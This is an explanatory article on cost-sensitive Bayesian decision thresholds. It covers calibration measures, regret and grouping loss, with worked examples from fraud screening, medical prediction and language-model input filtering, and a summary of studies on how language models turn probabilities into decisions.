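# Cost-Sensitive Bayesian Decision Rules under Adversarial Inputs and Miscalibrated Probabilities

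## The decision rule and the numbers it needs

A cost-sensitive Bayesian decision rule is a way to choose between actions when some mistakes are worse than others. The user estimates the probability of each state of the world given the evidence, uses those probabilities to calculate the average cost of each action, and chooses the action with the lowest average. Banks use such rules to refuse card payments, clinicians to decide whether to biopsy a suspected cancer, and mail providers to block phishing. Software companies now also use them to screen text before it reaches a language model. In the simplest version, every input is either harmful or harmless and the only actions are block and allow, so the rule is to compare the probability that the input is harmful with a threshold.

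If the probability is correct, no other rule does better on average. In practice, a model supplies only an estimate, which can be wrong. In spam, fraud and attacks on language models, an adversary wants that estimate to be low.

The usual reference for the rule is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), but the idea is older. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) traces it to early cost/loss models and, independently, to Pauker and Kassirer's work on medical decisions.

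### From four costs to one threshold

Two actions and two kinds of input give four outcomes. Blocking a harmless input is a false alarm, at cost $c_{FP}$ (for "false positive"). Letting a harmful input through is a miss, at cost $c_{FN}$ (for "false negative"). Correct decisions may cost something too, so let $c_{TP}$ be the cost of blocking a harmful input and $c_{TN}$ the cost of allowing a harmless one. Finally, let $p$ be the true risk: the probability that the input is harmful, given everything its content could reveal. Then

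$$\text{expected cost of blocking} = p\,c_{TP} + (1-p)\,c_{FP}$$

$$\text{expected cost of allowing} = p\,c_{FN} + (1-p)\,c_{TN}$$

Blocking is at least as good as allowing when the cost of blocking is no larger than the cost of allowing. Moving the terms in $p$ to one side and those in $1-p$ to the other gives

$$(1-p)(c_{FP}-c_{TN}) \le p\,(c_{FN}-c_{TP}).$$

The threshold $t^*$ is the value of $p$ at which the two sides are equal:

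$$t^* = \frac{c_{FP}-c_{TN}}{(c_{FP}-c_{TN})+(c_{FN}-c_{TP})}.$$

The system should block when $p \ge t^*$, although at equality either action is optimal. Perello Nieto's *Introduction to Optimal Decision Making* gives an example in which correct decisions bring a gain, expressed as a negative cost. The costs are −5 for catching a positive case, −1 for passing a negative one, 10 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 2/17, or about 0.12.

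The rule assumes that each mistake costs more than the correct decision for the same input, two requirements that Elkan calls the "reasonableness" conditions. If a false alarm cost no more than correctly allowing a harmless input, while a miss still cost more than a correct block, the best policy would be to block every input, regardless of the probability that it is harmful.

If correct decisions cost nothing, the formula shrinks to

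$$t^* = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}} = \frac{c_{FP}}{K},$$

where $K = c_{FP}+c_{FN}$ is the total error cost.

The threshold depends only on differences between costs, so multiplying every cost by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, changes no decision. However, a cost table can give the right threshold and still give wrong total costs. Elkan criticises a well-known dataset of German loan applicants whose cost table assigns 0 to refusing a bad applicant, 1 to refusing a good one, 5 to approving a bad one and 0 to approving a good one. Refusing an applicant leaves the bank's money unchanged in either case, so the two refusal costs should be equal. On a consistent baseline, the costs are 0, 0, 5 and −1, in the same order. Both tables give a threshold of 1/6. But the bank's assets differ by 8 units between a group with one applicant of each of the four types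 and a group of four borrowers who all repay, whereas the faulty table gives a difference of 6. Comparing the total costs of two screening systems therefore requires the consistent table.

Costs can also vary from one input to the next. In Elkan's credit-card example, refusing a fraudulent payment of $x$ dollars is worth \$20, refusing a legitimate one loses \$20 in annoyance, approving a fraudulent one loses $x$, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of $x$. Under the formula, the bank should refuse a \$50 payment when the probability of fraud is above about 0.23 and a \$1,000 payment when it is above about 0.04, so it can be right to refuse a large payment that is very probably legitimate.

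### A screening system with a threshold of 0.05

If a false alarm in a screening system costs 1, a miss costs 19 and correct decisions are free, then $K = 20$ and $t^* = 1/20 = 0.05$. This cost ratio is not extreme. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) sets the cost of a missed phishing email at 20 times that of a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1/21, or 4.8%.

Here are the expected costs for three inputs:

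| True risk $p$ | Cost of blocking, $(1-p)\times 1$ | Cost of allowing, $p \times 19$ | Cheaper action | Saving over the other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.38 | allow | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 3.80 | block | 3.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 17.10 | block | 17.00 |

The saving in the last column is always $K$ times the distance between the true risk and the threshold. For the input at 0.20, that is 20 × 0.15 = 3. $K$ therefore converts a gap in probability into a gap in expected cost, and does the same when a probability is wrong.

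The system should clearly block the input at 0.90. The one at 0.20 is probably harmless, but allowing inputs like it has a higher total cost than blocking them. Of a hundred such inputs, eighty are harmless, and blocking them all has a total cost of 80. Allowing them all lets twenty harmful ones through, for a total cost of 380. Such an input has moderate risk, meaning that its true risk is above $t^*$ but well below one half, so the system should block it. A classifier that picks the more likely label would allow it.

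Many real systems can take a third action and send the input to a person for review. If the cost of review is low enough, this action has the lowest expected cost over some middle range of probabilities.

### Log-odds and the base rate of harm

Bayes' theorem has a simple form in odds, the ratio $p/(1-p)$. If $\pi$ is the base rate, meaning the share of all inputs that are harmful, then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{harmless})}.$$

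The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the evidence is among harmful inputs than among harmless ones. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so independent pieces of evidence add on the log-odds scale, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. If correct decisions incur no loss, the threshold in odds is $c_{FP}/c_{FN}$. The screening system should therefore block when the log-odds reach $\ln(1/19) \approx -2.94$. The inputs with probabilities 0.02, 0.20 and 0.90 have log-odds of −3.89, −1.39 and +2.20, so the system should block the last two.

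If one input in a hundred is harmful, and a message contains a phrase 25 times as common in harmful inputs as in harmless ones, the prior odds are 1/99 and the posterior odds are 25/99. The true risk is about 0.20, so the system should block the message. If the base rate falls to one in a thousand, the same phrase yields odds of 25/999 and a true risk of about 0.024, so the system should allow it. At a base rate of 5%, the true risk is about 0.57, and even an input with no evidence either way has a risk exactly equal to the threshold.

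A change in the base rate of harm can change the right decision even when the input and the costs stay the same. A model trained when harm was ten times as common will still return 0.20. Its error in log-odds is the same for every input, about 2.3 here, so subtracting that constant corrects it.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the correction for any number of classes, and Elkan proves a two-class version. With two classes, the correction multiplies the model's odds by the new prior odds and divides by the old. It can make a large difference in medical case-control studies, which often recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people. Suppose a model trained on such a sample gives a patient a 0.90 probability of disease, which is odds of 9. In a population where 1% have the disease, the corrected odds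 are 9 × 1/99, a probability of about 0.08.

Saerens and colleagues estimate an unknown new base rate from unlabelled inputs. They start from the old rate, correct the probabilities, average them to get a new rate, and repeat until the estimates converge. On an artificial dataset, they trained a network on equal classes and then tested it where one class made up only 10%. The procedure overestimated that share at 14.7%, but still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% using the true rate.

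Both versions of the correction assume that harmful and harmless inputs each look the same as before and that only their numbers have changed. This is reasonable when a disease becomes rarer, but not when a fraudster has learned which phrases to avoid.

### Scores, calibration and regret

The rule requires the true risk $p$, and a model supplies a score $s$, its estimate of $p$. The score may come from a spam filter, a fraud model or a typed decision model, which returns probabilities over options supplied by the caller. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) reports that typed decision models do this in one pass, without generating text. TypeSafe AI introduced the name "System One model" for them in September 2026, and its founder promised "calibrated probabilities and confidence scores" with every answer (Almeida, 2026,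 *Introducing System One Models and Jev*).

The calibration curve $c(s)$ is the fraction of inputs given score $s$ that are harmful. Scores are calibrated if $c(s) = s$ at every score the model uses. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) shows that applying $t^*$ to $c(s)$ is the best decision rule that uses only the score.

Calibration is a property of a model's scores on a particular population, not of the model alone, as *System One Models for Wireless Decision-Making* (2026) also argues for typed decision models. Sharma and colleagues tested several of these models on customer messages and raised the share of angry messages to 80%. The probabilities from TypeSafe's model and two of the larger open models changed with the share. Two smaller models of a different design kept returning probabilities suited to a low share and lost accuracy.

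The most common summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an evaluator sorts inputs into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the observed frequency of harm in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by how many inputs fall in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{harmful fraction in } b - \text{average score in } b\,\bigr|.$$

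Suppose a model gives 900 inputs a score of 0.01, of which 9 are harmful, and 100 inputs a score of 0.20, of which 40 are harmful. The scores of 0.01 are exactly right, but the scores of 0.20 are too low by 0.20, since $c(0.20) = 0.40$. The ECE is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02.

The Brier score, introduced for weather forecasting in 1950, is the mean squared difference between the model's score and the outcome, counting harmful as 1 and harmless as 0. Lower is better, and for these 1,000 inputs it is about 0.037. Unlike ECE, it measures how well the model separates harmful inputs from harmless ones as well as how closely its scores match the observed frequencies. A forecaster minimises the expected Brier score only by reporting the probability they actually believe.

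Flores and colleagues point out that a forecast that assigns every input the same score can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. In the example, 49 of the 1,000 inputs are harmful, so a model that always returned 0.049 would have an ECE of zero. Its Brier score would be worse, about 0.047. With the threshold at 0.05, it would allow every input, and the 49 misses would cost 49 × 19 = 931. The model with the ECE of 0.02 would block its hundred high-scoring inputs, with 60 false alarms and 9 misses, at a cost of 60 + 9 × 19 = 231.

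A published ECE also depends on how the evaluator draws the bins, as Rafe and Das note. Even a perfectly calibrated model can have a nonzero ECE on a finite sample by chance, so Sharma and colleagues compare each measured ECE with the value such a model would get on the same number of items. For almost every model and question they tested, the measured ECE was higher than that value, often several times higher. Their ECE uses the model's confidence in its top answer, which is a common choice. For a yes-or-no question, this puts harm scores of 0.20 and 0.80 in the same bin, because the top answer has 80% confidence in both cases, so errors at the two ends can cancel.

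Regret is the expected cost of the decision taken minus that of the best available decision. For the earlier message whose true risk fell to 0.024 while its score stayed at 0.20, blocking has an expected cost of 0.98 and allowing has an expected cost of 0.46, so the regret from blocking it is about 0.51. A wrong score causes no regret if it still leads to the right decision, as when an input with a true risk of 0.40 is scored 0.20. Blocking an input with a true risk of 0.20 also causes no regret, even if the input turns out to be harmless and the block costs 1, because blocking had the lower expected cost.

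### Evidence, probability and costs

An error can enter the rule through the evidence, the probability or the costs, and they call for different remedies.

The evidence is the input the model receives, such as the words of an email, the amount of a payment, or the text of a prompt. In adversarial settings, the attacker controls much of it. A fraudster can get a lower score by removing a telltale phrase, without changing the costs or the model.

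The probability can be wrong even without tampering. In Sharma and colleagues' phishing test, TypeSafe's model was underconfident, so its probability of phishing was nearly always above the 4.8% threshold, even for legitimate mail. The rule therefore flagged 498 of 500 emails.

People set the costs, often by guesswork. Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, ask whether missing a malignant tumour is 10, 100 or 1,000 times worse than a false positive. If correct decisions have no cost, the corresponding thresholds are about 0.09, 0.01 and 0.001. For their experiments on photographs, the researchers acknowledge that they chose the costs mostly arbitrarily.

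Changing the costs should change the threshold but not the probability. Language models asked for both at once do not reliably keep them separate. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) asked four language-model systems to review 720 software patches, half of which failed their tests, and to give the probability that each patch would fail. On a matched set of these patches, they then changed only the stated policy and the threshold that follows from it, moving from equal costs to a tenfold penalty for accepting a bad patch. The reported probabilities changed by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average. Much of that change is noise, since the answers also vary when the prompt stays the same. The change beyond this ordinary variation was 2 to 7 points, and for one of the four systems it was too small to distinguish from zero. When shown mild evidence,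 one model gave the threshold as its probability in 37 of 80 cases.

The effect on decisions was larger than those few points suggest. Under the tenfold penalty, all four systems' own decisions cost about 1.4 to 3.7 times as much as rejecting every patch. When Kudum and colleagues took the probabilities given under equal costs and applied the stricter threshold in ordinary code, the cost fell to between 1.00 and 1.13 times that of rejecting every patch. This removed most of the excess cost, but at that penalty the systems were still no better than rejecting everything.

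## How an error in the probability becomes a costly decision

An error in the score costs something only when it changes the decision. To see how much, take all the inputs that receive a score $s$. A fraction $c(s)$ of them are harmful, so with free correct decisions, blocking them costs $(1-c(s))\,c_{FP}$ per input on average and allowing them costs $c(s)\,c_{FN}$. Since $c_{FP} = K t^*$, the difference is

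$$c(s)\,c_{FN} - (1-c(s))\,c_{FP} = K\,c(s) - c_{FP} = K\,(c(s)-t^*).$$

Allowing is the dearer action when $c(s)$ is above the threshold, and blocking is the dearer action when it is below. But the system compares $s$ with the threshold, not $c(s)$. It therefore picks the worse action exactly when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of $t^*$:

$$R(s) = \begin{cases} K\,|c(s)-t^*| & \text{if } s \text{ and } c(s) \text{ lie on opposite sides of } t^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

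Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove this formula for the general case, in which correct decisions can also have costs and $K$ becomes the denominator of the full threshold formula. The regret here is the loss relative to the best rule that uses only the score. Inputs with the same score can still differ in true risk, and the resulting grouping loss adds further regret.

In the screening system with $K = 20$ and $t^* = 0.05$, suppose that 10% of the inputs with a score of 0.03 are harmful. The system allows them, at an expected cost of 0.10 × 19 = 1.90 each, when blocking would have cost 0.90. The regret is 1.0, which is 20 × |0.10 − 0.05|. Suppose also that 90% of the inputs with a score of 0.60 are harmful. The error in the probability is now 0.30, more than four times the 0.07 in the first case, but the regret is zero because 0.60 and 0.90 are both above the threshold and the system correctly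 blocks these inputs.

Once a score is on the wrong side of the threshold, its exact value doesn't affect the expected loss. If 10% of a group is harmful, a score of 0.001 leads to the same decision, and so the same expected loss, as a score of 0.049.

### Why a small calibration error can cost more than a large one

ECE averages the gap between score and frequency without regard to where the threshold is. Suppose two systems each screen 1,000 inputs and correctly give 900 of them a score of 0.01. They differ in the other hundred:

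| | Score of the other 100 | Harmful among them | ECE | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.60 | 90 | 0.030 | 0 |
| System B | 0.03 | 10 | 0.007 | 100 |

System B's ECE is less than a quarter of System A's, but System B lets through ten harmful inputs at a total cost of 190. Blocking all one hundred inputs would have cost 90.

Averaged over all inputs, the regret is at most $K \times \text{ECE}$. When a score leads to the wrong decision, the threshold lies between $s$ and $c(s)$, so $c(s)$ is no farther from the threshold than from $s$. Jakaite and Schetinin (2026) use this step in *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* to bound the cost of miscalibration in medical screening. For System B the bound is 20 × 0.007 = 0.14 per input, and the actual regret is 0.10.

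When the threshold is low, this ceiling is often too high to be useful. If the ECE equals $t^*$, the ceiling is $K t^* = c_{FP}$, the cost of a false alarm on every input. In the screening system, an ECE of 0.05 is compatible with no regret or with a regret of nearly 1 per input.

The ceiling also assumes that the evaluator measures the gap separately at each score. If harm scores are sorted into fifteen equal-width bins instead, the lowest bin runs from 0 to 0.067 and contains the threshold of 0.05. Underestimates on one side of the threshold can then cancel overestimates on the other, which hides errors that matter to the decision.

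### Averaging over thresholds

Flores and colleagues point out that, for one fixed cost ratio, a model can support the right decisions even if its scores are calibrated only at the threshold. But the costs are often guesses, or differ between users of the same model, so it makes sense to ask how much regret a wrong score causes on average over many thresholds.

Hold $K$ fixed and let the threshold $t$ be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If $s$ is below $c$, the score causes regret only for thresholds between them, so the average is

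$$\int_s^c K\,(c-t)\,dt = \frac{K\,(c-s)^2}{2}.$$

The result is the same when $s$ is above $c$. With $K = 20$, the average regret is 0.049 for the score of 0.03 with a frequency of 0.10, and 0.90 for the score of 0.60 with a frequency of 0.90. This order is the reverse of the one at the threshold of 0.05. An error that is harmless for one user can therefore be the more serious one for a population of users with varied costs.

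The squared gap is also part of the Brier score. Among inputs with score $s$, the expected Brier score is

$$c\,(1-s)^2 + (1-c)\,s^2 = (c-s)^2 + c\,(1-c).$$

The last term does not depend on the score. The threshold-averaged regret is $K/2$ times the squared gap, so recalibration that lowers the Brier score by 0.01 saves an average of 0.10 per decision at $K = 20$.

The whole Brier score, not just its calibration part, is twice the decision cost averaged uniformly over thresholds from 0 to 1. With $K = 1$, a false alarm at threshold $t$ costs $t$ and a miss costs $1-t$. A harmless input with score $s$ causes a false alarm at every threshold below $s$, for a total cost of $\int_0^s t\,dt = s^2/2$. A harmful input causes a miss at every threshold above $s$, for a total cost of $(1-s)^2/2$. Each total is half of the input's Brier penalty.

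Schervish showed that every strictly proper scoring rule, one that a forecaster can optimise only by reporting the true probability, is a mixture of cost-weighted errors of this kind. Flores and colleagues trace the integral form of this result, known as the Schervish representation, to earlier work by Shuford and colleagues. Proper scoring rules differ in how they weight the thresholds. The Brier score weights them all equally. The log score penalises a forecast by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Its weights are proportional to $1/(t(1-t))$, so a threshold of 0.05 counts about five times as much as a threshold of 0.5.

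A user who knows the approximate costs has no reason to average over the whole range of thresholds. Flores and colleagues average over a bounded range of base rates of disease. Applying the same idea to thresholds between 0.02 and 0.10 gives an average regret of about 0.61 for the score of 0.03 and, again, zero for the score of 0.60.

### Overconfidence and underconfidence at a low threshold

An overconfident model gives scores that are too close to 0 or 1. Jakaite and Schetinin work through an example from knee osteoarthritis detection, in which a miss costs 2 and a false alarm costs 1, so the threshold is 1/3. Patients fall into three equally large groups with true probabilities of 0.15, 0.40 and 0.75. The correct policy is to classify the last two groups as positive, at an average cost of 0.383 per patient.

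Suppose a model triples every log-odds, which cubes the odds. The middle group's odds of 2/3 become 8/27, a probability of 0.229. That is below the threshold of 1/3, so the model now classifies these patients as healthy. The average cost rises by about 17% to 0.450, exactly the same as with correct probabilities and a threshold of one half, so the overconfidence cancels the whole benefit of choosing the right threshold.

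Overconfidence does more damage when the threshold is lower. In the screening system, an input with a true risk of 0.20 has odds of 1/4. If a model cubes the odds, they become 1/64 and the score falls to 0.015, so the system allows an input that it should block, with a regret of 3.0. The system also wrongly allows every other input with a true risk between 0.05 and about 0.27, the moderate-risk inputs that the low threshold was meant to block. The distortion changes no decisions outside this range, even above one half, where it pushes scores upwards.

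Underconfidence pulls scores towards one half and causes false alarms instead. If a model divides every log-odds by three, an input with a true risk of 0.01 gets a score of 0.18, and the system blocks it, along with every other input whose true risk is above about 1 in 6,900. The regret on any of these inputs cannot exceed $K t^* = 1$, whereas the overconfident model's regret reaches about 4.5. But most traffic is harmless, so the smaller regret can occur far more often.

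### When moving the threshold is enough

Both distortions preserve the order of the scores, so a different threshold can undo their effect on decisions. In the osteoarthritis example, the overconfident model turns a true probability of 1/3 (odds of 1/2) into a score of 1/9 (odds of 1/8). Acting on every score above 1/9 therefore gives the same decisions as correcting the scores and keeping the threshold of 1/3.

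Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that moving the threshold works whenever the calibration curve never falls as the score rises. The new threshold is the lowest score at which the curve is at or above $t^*$. Moving the threshold does not reduce the amount of data needed, because finding that score also requires an estimate of the curve.

If the curve falls anywhere, the two methods can lead to different decisions. Suppose that 10% of inputs with a score of 0.02 are harmful, 1% of those with a score of 0.04, and 40% of those with a score of 0.30. The best policy blocks the first and third groups and allows the second, which no single threshold on the original scores can do. Recalibration replaces the scores with 0.10, 0.01 and 0.40, and the threshold of 0.05 then works. Recalibrated scores are also easier to reuse when costs change, because the user only has to compute a new $t^*$. Both methods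 need data for estimating the curve. Without that data, the designer needs a threshold that tolerates errors in the probability.

### Net benefit and models that do worse than no model

Medical researchers usually measure the value of a decision rule by its net benefit. At a threshold $t$, for $N$ patients of whom the rule correctly flags $TP$ and wrongly flags $FP$,

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N}\times\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

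The factor $t/(1-t)$ is the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss. At a threshold of 20% it is 1/4, so one true positive offsets four false positives. A clinician might say they would do at most five biopsies to find one cancer. When correct decisions have zero cost, net benefit equals the base rate minus $\text{average cost}/c_{FN}$, so it ranks rules in the same order as expected cost.

Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero. Flagging everybody has a positive net benefit at thresholds below the base rate and a negative one at thresholds above it. Neither policy needs a model, so a model that does worse than either of them at a given threshold is harmful at that threshold.

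Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, used simulations to estimate how often miscalibration makes a model harmful in this sense. Each simulation had 500,000 patients and one normally distributed predictor. Base rates were 1%, 20% or 70%, and the model's ability to rank patients ranged from poor to nearly perfect (an AUC of 0.57 to 0.998, where 0.5 is chance). Because they had built the population, they could compute every patient's true risk. They then distorted these risks by shifting the log-odds up or down, or by stretching or compressing them, neither of which changes the ranking.

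Distorting the probabilities generally lowered net benefit, but less when the model ranked patients well or the threshold was close to the base rate. Models that overestimated risk sometimes did worse than flagging nobody when the threshold was above the base rate, and models that underestimated risk sometimes did worse than flagging everybody when it was below. Overconfident models could do either, while underconfident models lost net benefit but did neither. With a 20% base rate and the most overconfident model, the calibration curve crossed the line of perfect calibration at a risk of 28%, and a threshold of 28% lost no net benefit, as the regret formula implies.

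Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, explains this pattern with two conditions. A model beats flagging nobody exactly when the event rate among the patients it flags is above the threshold, and it beats flagging everybody exactly when the event rate among the patients it does not flag is below the threshold. If a model is underconfident and the threshold is below the base rate, any patient it leaves unflagged has a score below the threshold and a true risk that is lower still, so the model cannot do worse than flagging everybody.

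Van Calster and Vickers found the same problem in real patients. After chemotherapy for metastatic testicular cancer, surgeons often remove lymph nodes, which does not help if the remaining tissue is benign. The researchers built a model to predict benign tissue from 150 patients in Norway and tested it on 315 in Indiana. The share with benign tissue was 52% in Norway but 27% in Indiana, and the model was clearly overconfident in the Indiana group. At thresholds up to 0.15 it did worse than assuming that everyone's tissue was benign, and between 0.65 and 0.90 it did worse than assuming that no one's was. Recalibration removed the harm in both ranges, but the researchers fitted and tested the correction on the same 315 patients, so it would probably work less well on new ones.

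A miscalibrated model can beat both default policies and still gain substantially from recalibration. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues cite one in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*. For example, suppose the screening system blocks 100 inputs with a score of 0.10, of which one is harmful, and 100 with a score of 0.80, of which 80 are harmful. About 40% of the blocked inputs are harmful, far above the threshold of 5%. But blocking the first hundred costs 99, when allowing them would have cost 19. To avoid regret, the frequency of harm at every score, not just on average, has to be on the same side of the threshold as the score.

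### When the top answer is cheaper than the probabilities

A user of a typed decision model can ignore its probabilities and act on its top answer, the option with the highest probability. With calibrated probabilities this would be a mistake whenever costs are unequal. Sharma and colleagues measured what happens with real ones. In one test, six models assigned priorities from 0 to 4 to 500 customer-support tickets. Each level too low cost 2 and each level too high cost 1. These are the costs per 10,000 decisions:

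| Model | Acting on the top answer | Acting on the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Jev (TypeSafe) | 1,080 | 2,300 |
| Kev, 9 billion parameters | 4,780 | 7,960 |
| Kev, 4 billion | 8,980 | 5,000 |
| Kev, 0.8 billion | 13,580 | 9,860 |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 11,924 | 10,802 |
| Laya, English version | 12,740 | 11,840 |

Using the probabilities raised the cost for the two most accurate models, Jev and the largest Kev, and the 95% intervals for both differences exclude zero. It clearly lowered the cost for the two smaller Kev models. Laya's gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

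The cause was underconfidence. With these costs, the rule raises a ticket by one level when the model gives the higher levels more than a third of the probability. This lowers the expected cost if the model is calibrated. But Jev's top answers were right more often than its probabilities implied, so most of the tickets that the rule moved were already at the correct level. The loss grew with the cost ratio. When rating a ticket one level too low cost 20 times as much as rating it one level too high, acting on Jev's probabilities cost 6.5 times as much as acting on its top answers.

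The phishing test, in which the rule flagged 498 of 500 emails, supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence. Acting on Jev's top answers cost 3,200 per 10,000 decisions and acting on its probabilities cost 4,820, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a larger sample of 3,000 emails, the loss came from a single email template. For all five of the other models, using the probabilities greatly reduced the cost, in one case from 85,600 to 4,860. However, four of the five ended up at 4,860, exactly the cost of flagging every email, so their savings show only that flagging everything was better than trusting their top answers. Only the English version of Laya did better, at 3,820.

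These results probably overstate how well acting on the model's top answer works. Sharma and colleagues generated the items from templates and labeled each one by a stated rule, so a perfect reader would be certain of every label. Real traffic contains inputs of moderate risk, and acting on the top answer lets all of them through, however good the model is.

### Whether language models act on their own probabilities

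The regret formula assumes that the score is reliably compared with the threshold. When a language model both estimates the probability and chooses the action, that comparison can also fail. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, using six small open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. They turned records from 20 public datasets, on subjects such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions and spam, into 200 short written cases. They first asked each model for the probability of the event, without mentioning actions or payoffs. Then, in a new conversation, they gave the model the same evidence and a decision to make, and asked for both a probability and a choice. They used five cost ratios, with thresholds from 0.091 to 0.909, and eight ways of describing the payoffs, such as an insurance premium or a bet.

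When the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted the probability they had given in the same response, compared with the half expected from a coin flip. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Written reasoning lowered the rate to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger models, but the smaller ones still erred on 15% to 50% of items.

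The probabilities also changed when the payoffs were shown, although the evidence had not. For direct answers, the shift was 0.16 to 0.24 beyond ordinary sampling noise, which is more than the lowest threshold in the study. Ordinary code can compare the probability with the threshold, as in Kudum and colleagues' patch-review experiment, but it cannot correct a probability that the payoffs have already distorted. It is safer to ask the model for the probability before showing it any costs. Larger commercial models may need this precaution less, since Yamin and colleagues report that earlier tests found frontier models imperfect but fairly coherent.

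Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned the models to keep their original probability and take the action it implied, which helped a good deal. Three of the models misapplied the costs on fewer than 2% of items when they reasoned in writing and the payoffs came in a familiar form. Models trained to answer directly still erred on 16% to 43% of items when the training had left out that whole type of payoff description. Because the training only rewards acting consistently with the probability, a model can pass the test perfectly and still incur regret if its probability is wrong.

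In another test, half of the prompts left out one or both of the error costs, so no threshold existed for them. When the untrained models answered directly, they correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, on only 11% to 43% of the items.

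## Dangerous inputs behind a well-calibrated score

Recalibration corrects the average risk at each score, but inputs with the same score can still differ in risk. Suppose the screening system with $K = 20$ and $t^* = 0.05$ gives 1,000 inputs a score of 0.04. Of these, 900 have a true risk of 0.02 and 100 have a true risk of 0.22. On average, 18 + 22 = 40 are harmful, which is 4%, so the score is calibrated. It is also below the threshold, so the system allows all 1,000.

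That is the right decision for the 900. The other hundred have moderate risk, and allowing each of them carries a regret of 20 × (0.22 − 0.05) = 3.4. The expected totals for three policies are:

| Policy | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow all 1,000 | 0 | 40 | 760 |
| Block all 1,000 | 960 | 0 | 960 |
| Block only the 100 riskier inputs | 78 | 18 | 420 |

The system's total loss is 340 higher than necessary, or 0.34 per input. No threshold on the score can remove this excess, because all 1,000 inputs have the same score and so get the same decision. The calibration error at this score is zero, so an evaluator who checks only calibration will find nothing wrong.

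High overall accuracy doesn't rule out large errors within subgroups either. In a simulation in *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026), random forests often predicted better overall than a linear model but had larger average errors within subgroups.

### An attacker who sends only the riskier kind

The 4% figure holds for the mix of inputs on which the evaluator measured it, and an attacker can change that mix. If the attacker sends only the riskier kind, 22% of the inputs scored 0.04 are harmful, and the average regret rises from 0.34 to 3.4. The score is then miscalibrated for the inputs the system receives, even though nobody has altered an input or the model.

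More realistically, an attacker adds harmful inputs to ordinary traffic, which also raises the frequency of harm within the riskier kind. If the attacker adds 100 harmful inputs of that kind, 122 of the 200 inputs of that kind are harmful, or 61%. Among all 1,100 inputs scored 0.04, 140 are harmful, or 12.7%. The cost of allowing them all rises from 760 to 2,660.

If the operator notices and recalibrates, the score rises from 0.04 to 0.127 and the system blocks all 1,100 inputs. This stops the attack but causes 960 false alarms, 882 of them among the 900 low-risk inputs. A system that could separate the two kinds of input would still have a total loss of only 420, the same as before the attack, because it would already have been blocking the kind the attacker chose.

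### Grouping loss and the regret it causes

Grouping loss measures how much the true risk varies among inputs with the same score:

$$\text{GL}(s) = \text{Var}(p \mid \text{score} = s).$$

In the example, the two kinds of input lie 0.02 below and 0.18 above the average of 0.04, so the grouping loss is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.18² = 0.0036.

This variance is part of the Brier score. Among inputs with score $s$, the expected Brier score is

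$$(c-s)^2 + \text{GL}(s) + \text{average of } p(1-p).$$

Recalibration removes the first term, and a better model can also remove the second. The third comes from uncertainty in the outcome itself, and no model can reduce it without new evidence. For the inputs scored 0.04, the three terms are 0, 0.0036 and 0.0348. A perfect model would improve the Brier score by only about 9% but cut the decision cost per input by 45%, from 0.76 to 0.42.

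There is no exact formula for turning grouping loss into regret, because the same variance can arise from many different distributions of risk. It causes regret only if some inputs are on the other side of the threshold from their average. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove a lower bound on the average regret per input at each score:

$$R_{GL}(s) \ge K \max\bigl(0,\ \text{GL}(s) - V_{\min}\bigr).$$

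Here $V_{\min}$ is the largest variance that can occur without regret. It equals $c$ times the distance to the threshold when the average risk $c$ is below the threshold, and $(1-c)$ times that distance otherwise. For an average of 0.04, it is 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004. This variance would occur if a fifth of the inputs had no risk and the rest had a risk of 0.05, at which allowing is still optimal. The lower bound for the example is therefore 20 × (0.0036 − 0.0004) = 0.064.

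The actual average regret of 0.34 is more than five times this bound. The bound is low because it must hold for every distribution with the same mean and variance. In one such distribution, about one input in 300 is certain to be harmful and none of the others is above the threshold. A few inputs that are certain to be harmful produce as much variance as many inputs with moderate risk, but much less regret. A small grouping loss is therefore least reassuring when the hidden inputs have moderate risk.

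Perez-Lebel and colleagues also prove an upper bound:

$$R_{GL}(s) \le \frac{K}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{GL}(s) + (c-t^*)^2} - |c-t^*|\right).$$

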